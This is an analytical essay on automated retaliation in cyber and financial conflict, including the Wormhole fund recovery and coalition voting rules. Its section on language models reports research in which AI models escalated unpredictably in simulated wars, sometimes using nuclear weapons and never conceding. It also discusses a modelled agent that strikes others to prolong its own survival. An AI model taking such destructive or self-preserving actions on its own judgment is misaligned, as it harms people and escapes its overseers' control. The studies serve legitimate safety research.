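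The worst case is two automatic systems retaliating against each other. Suppose A mistakenly strikes B, and each system then answers every strike with one k times as strong. If k is 0.8, the exchange dies out, and the total damage is five times that of the first strike. If k is 1.2 and each reply takes a second, the strikes are about 56,000 times as strong after a minute, unless something fails first. Deterrence requires a k above 1 because some raids go unpunished, so the penalty for the others has to exceed the gain. Two systems that both follow this rule will escalate if each treats the other's retaliation as a new raid.

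A limit on the number or size of retaliatory strikes would stop the exchange, much as a five-second pause interrupted the selling in the 2010 flash crash. But a raider could use the limit to work out the most it can lose. The pricing programs that learned to punish each other avoided endless price wars because their punishments were brief and each could observe exactly what the other had done.

A defender can get much of the benefit of speed without striking back. On 30 November 2026 the FBI began a campaign that urges organisations to "defend at machine speed", according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. The FBI advises them to decide beforehand who can act in an emergency and to cut off an attacker's access after an account takeover. If the program cuts off access by mistake, the owner has locked out one of its own users, which is annoying but easy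 to reverse.

### The Wormhole recovery

In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million in ether from Wormhole, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. About a year later the thief put much of it into vaults on Oasis.app, a service for borrowing against digital money. The thief turned on a feature that let Oasis's software manage the vaults automatically, and Oasis held keys that could change that software.

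On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to retrieve the assets. Oasis used its keys to transfer control of them to a court-authorised third party. Blockworks put the recovery at about $140 million after repayment of the thief's loans, and traced the operation to Jump Crypto, a trading firm that had covered Wormhole's loss.

This was effectively a counterattack, because Oasis let someone take over the vaults without their holder's consent. The takeover used a vulnerability in Oasis's own access controls that it said was previously unknown. Unlike MonsterMind, however, it had reliable attribution and legal authority. The public ledger showed the stolen ether moving into the vaults, so nobody needed the thief's name to find it. If the court had chosen the wrong vaults, their owner could have asked it to reverse the order.

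Oasis said it had learned of the vulnerability only on 16 February, when a group of friendly hackers pointed it out. The court order therefore came at most five days later, which was fast enough only because the thief left the money in the vaults. The objection to the Cetus vote also applies here, since Oasis's customers now knew that the company could be made to empty their vaults.

### Language models in simulated conflicts

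A language model that decides whether to retaliate may be hard to predict. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 kinds of action, from sending messages to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack.

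All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when there was no conflict at the start. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected almost 32,000 of the models' written explanations for their moves. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them, and Anthropic's were the most forgiving. A raider that could tell which model was guarding an account might therefore target accounts whose guards were less likely to retaliate.

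Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and no model gave in to its opponent. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and when both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up. These results are some evidence against the argument that automatic retaliation deters by being credible, at least when the target is another program.

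The main doubt about these results is whether the models would act the same way with real weapons or real money. They may treat a crisis game as fiction, in which crises usually get worse, and including nuclear strikes in the list of actions can prompt models to choose them. The results also need a human comparison, because people escalate in war games too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) provided one by having 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices often matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed with the details of the scenario. None of these games involved theft by an unknown party, so they are better evidence of how unpredictable models can be than of how they would respond to such a theft.

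### Retaliation by vote

One safeguard is to require several parties to agree before anyone strikes back. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. An attacker gains B if the coalition does nothing and loses C if it retaliates. If the coalition retaliates after an attack with probability R, the attack is worth (1 − R)B − RC, so it pays when

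R < B/(B + C).

Lowering the voting threshold makes retaliation more likely, both after a real attack and by mistake. Suppose each of four members votes to retaliate 60 percent of the time after an attack and 20 percent of the time when the suspect has done nothing. This is one of the less favourable cases that Aambø examines. The table shows the chance of retaliation at each threshold and the largest gain that a $100 penalty can deter.

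| Votes needed | Retaliation after an attack | Mistaken retaliation | Gain deterred if the attacker loses the loot | Gain deterred if it keeps the loot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | $3,806 | $38 |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | $458 | $64 |
| 3 | 48% | 3% | $91 | $45 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% | $15 | $13 |

The fourth column follows Aambø's formula, in which retaliation takes away the attacker's gain and also costs it C. The formula leaves out the risk that an agent that abstains will be punished by mistake. A fast thief has often moved the loot before anyone can vote, so the last column instead uses the deterrence condition from the first section. Under that condition, a $100 penalty can deter a theft worth at most $100 times the difference between the chance of retaliation after attacking and the chance after abstaining. By that measure, requiring one vote to retaliate works less well than requiring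 two, because it punishes the innocent so often that abstaining offers little safety.

Aambø compares voting rules in 14 such cases and finds that it usually works best to give each of the four members one vote and retaliate if at least two vote for it. He calls this majority rule, although two votes out of four is only half. Leaving the decision to a single member works worst. Excluding one case in which the members are barely better than guessing, the two-vote rule retaliates after 92 percent of attacks on average and by mistake 12 percent of the time. Aambø presents these as illustrative patterns, not general results.

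The calculation assumes that members make their mistakes independently, which Aambø acknowledges is highly unlikely in a real coalition. It is even less likely among software agents. If the four voters are copies of one program looking at the same evidence, they all vote the same way, so the chances are 60 and 20 percent whatever the threshold, and voting adds nothing. Voters that differ and have separate evidence would be more useful, but collecting that evidence takes time. People are slower still, and voting on Sui took two days.

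### When unseen agents may respond

A counterattack may also draw a response from agents that the defender doesn't know about. Dam's preprint *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) examines an agent that has located another and must decide whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent aims to survive as long as possible and can never be sure that it has seen every agent nearby. The paper does not model punishment after a theft, so it is relevant only to the danger of striking.

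In one example, the located agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. Its attacks succeed 99 percent of the time, and a strike against it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Even without an attack, the defender has a 90 percent chance of surviving each step. If nobody else acts, a defender that strikes is present at the start of 2.63 of the three steps on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.722 steps.

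But an unseen agent might have destroyed the aggressor anyway. It might then protect the defender if it had held back, or attack it if it had struck. In that case striking costs the defender up to 0.9 steps. Striking is therefore sure to be better on average only while the chance of an unseen agent acting is at most

0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445.

Above that limit, whether striking is the better choice depends on what the defender believes the unseen agents would do. The limit falls to 0.398 over six later steps instead of two, and to 0.039 over two hundred. It falls so steeply because unseen agents might help a peaceful defender. If the defender can rule that out, the limit over two hundred steps is 0.474.

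In this model, striking is riskier when unseen agents can respond quickly. Over six later steps, the limit is 0.768 if they need five steps to respond and 0.398 if they can respond in one. A defender on a fast network would be closer to the lower figure, because unseen agents could respond almost at once.
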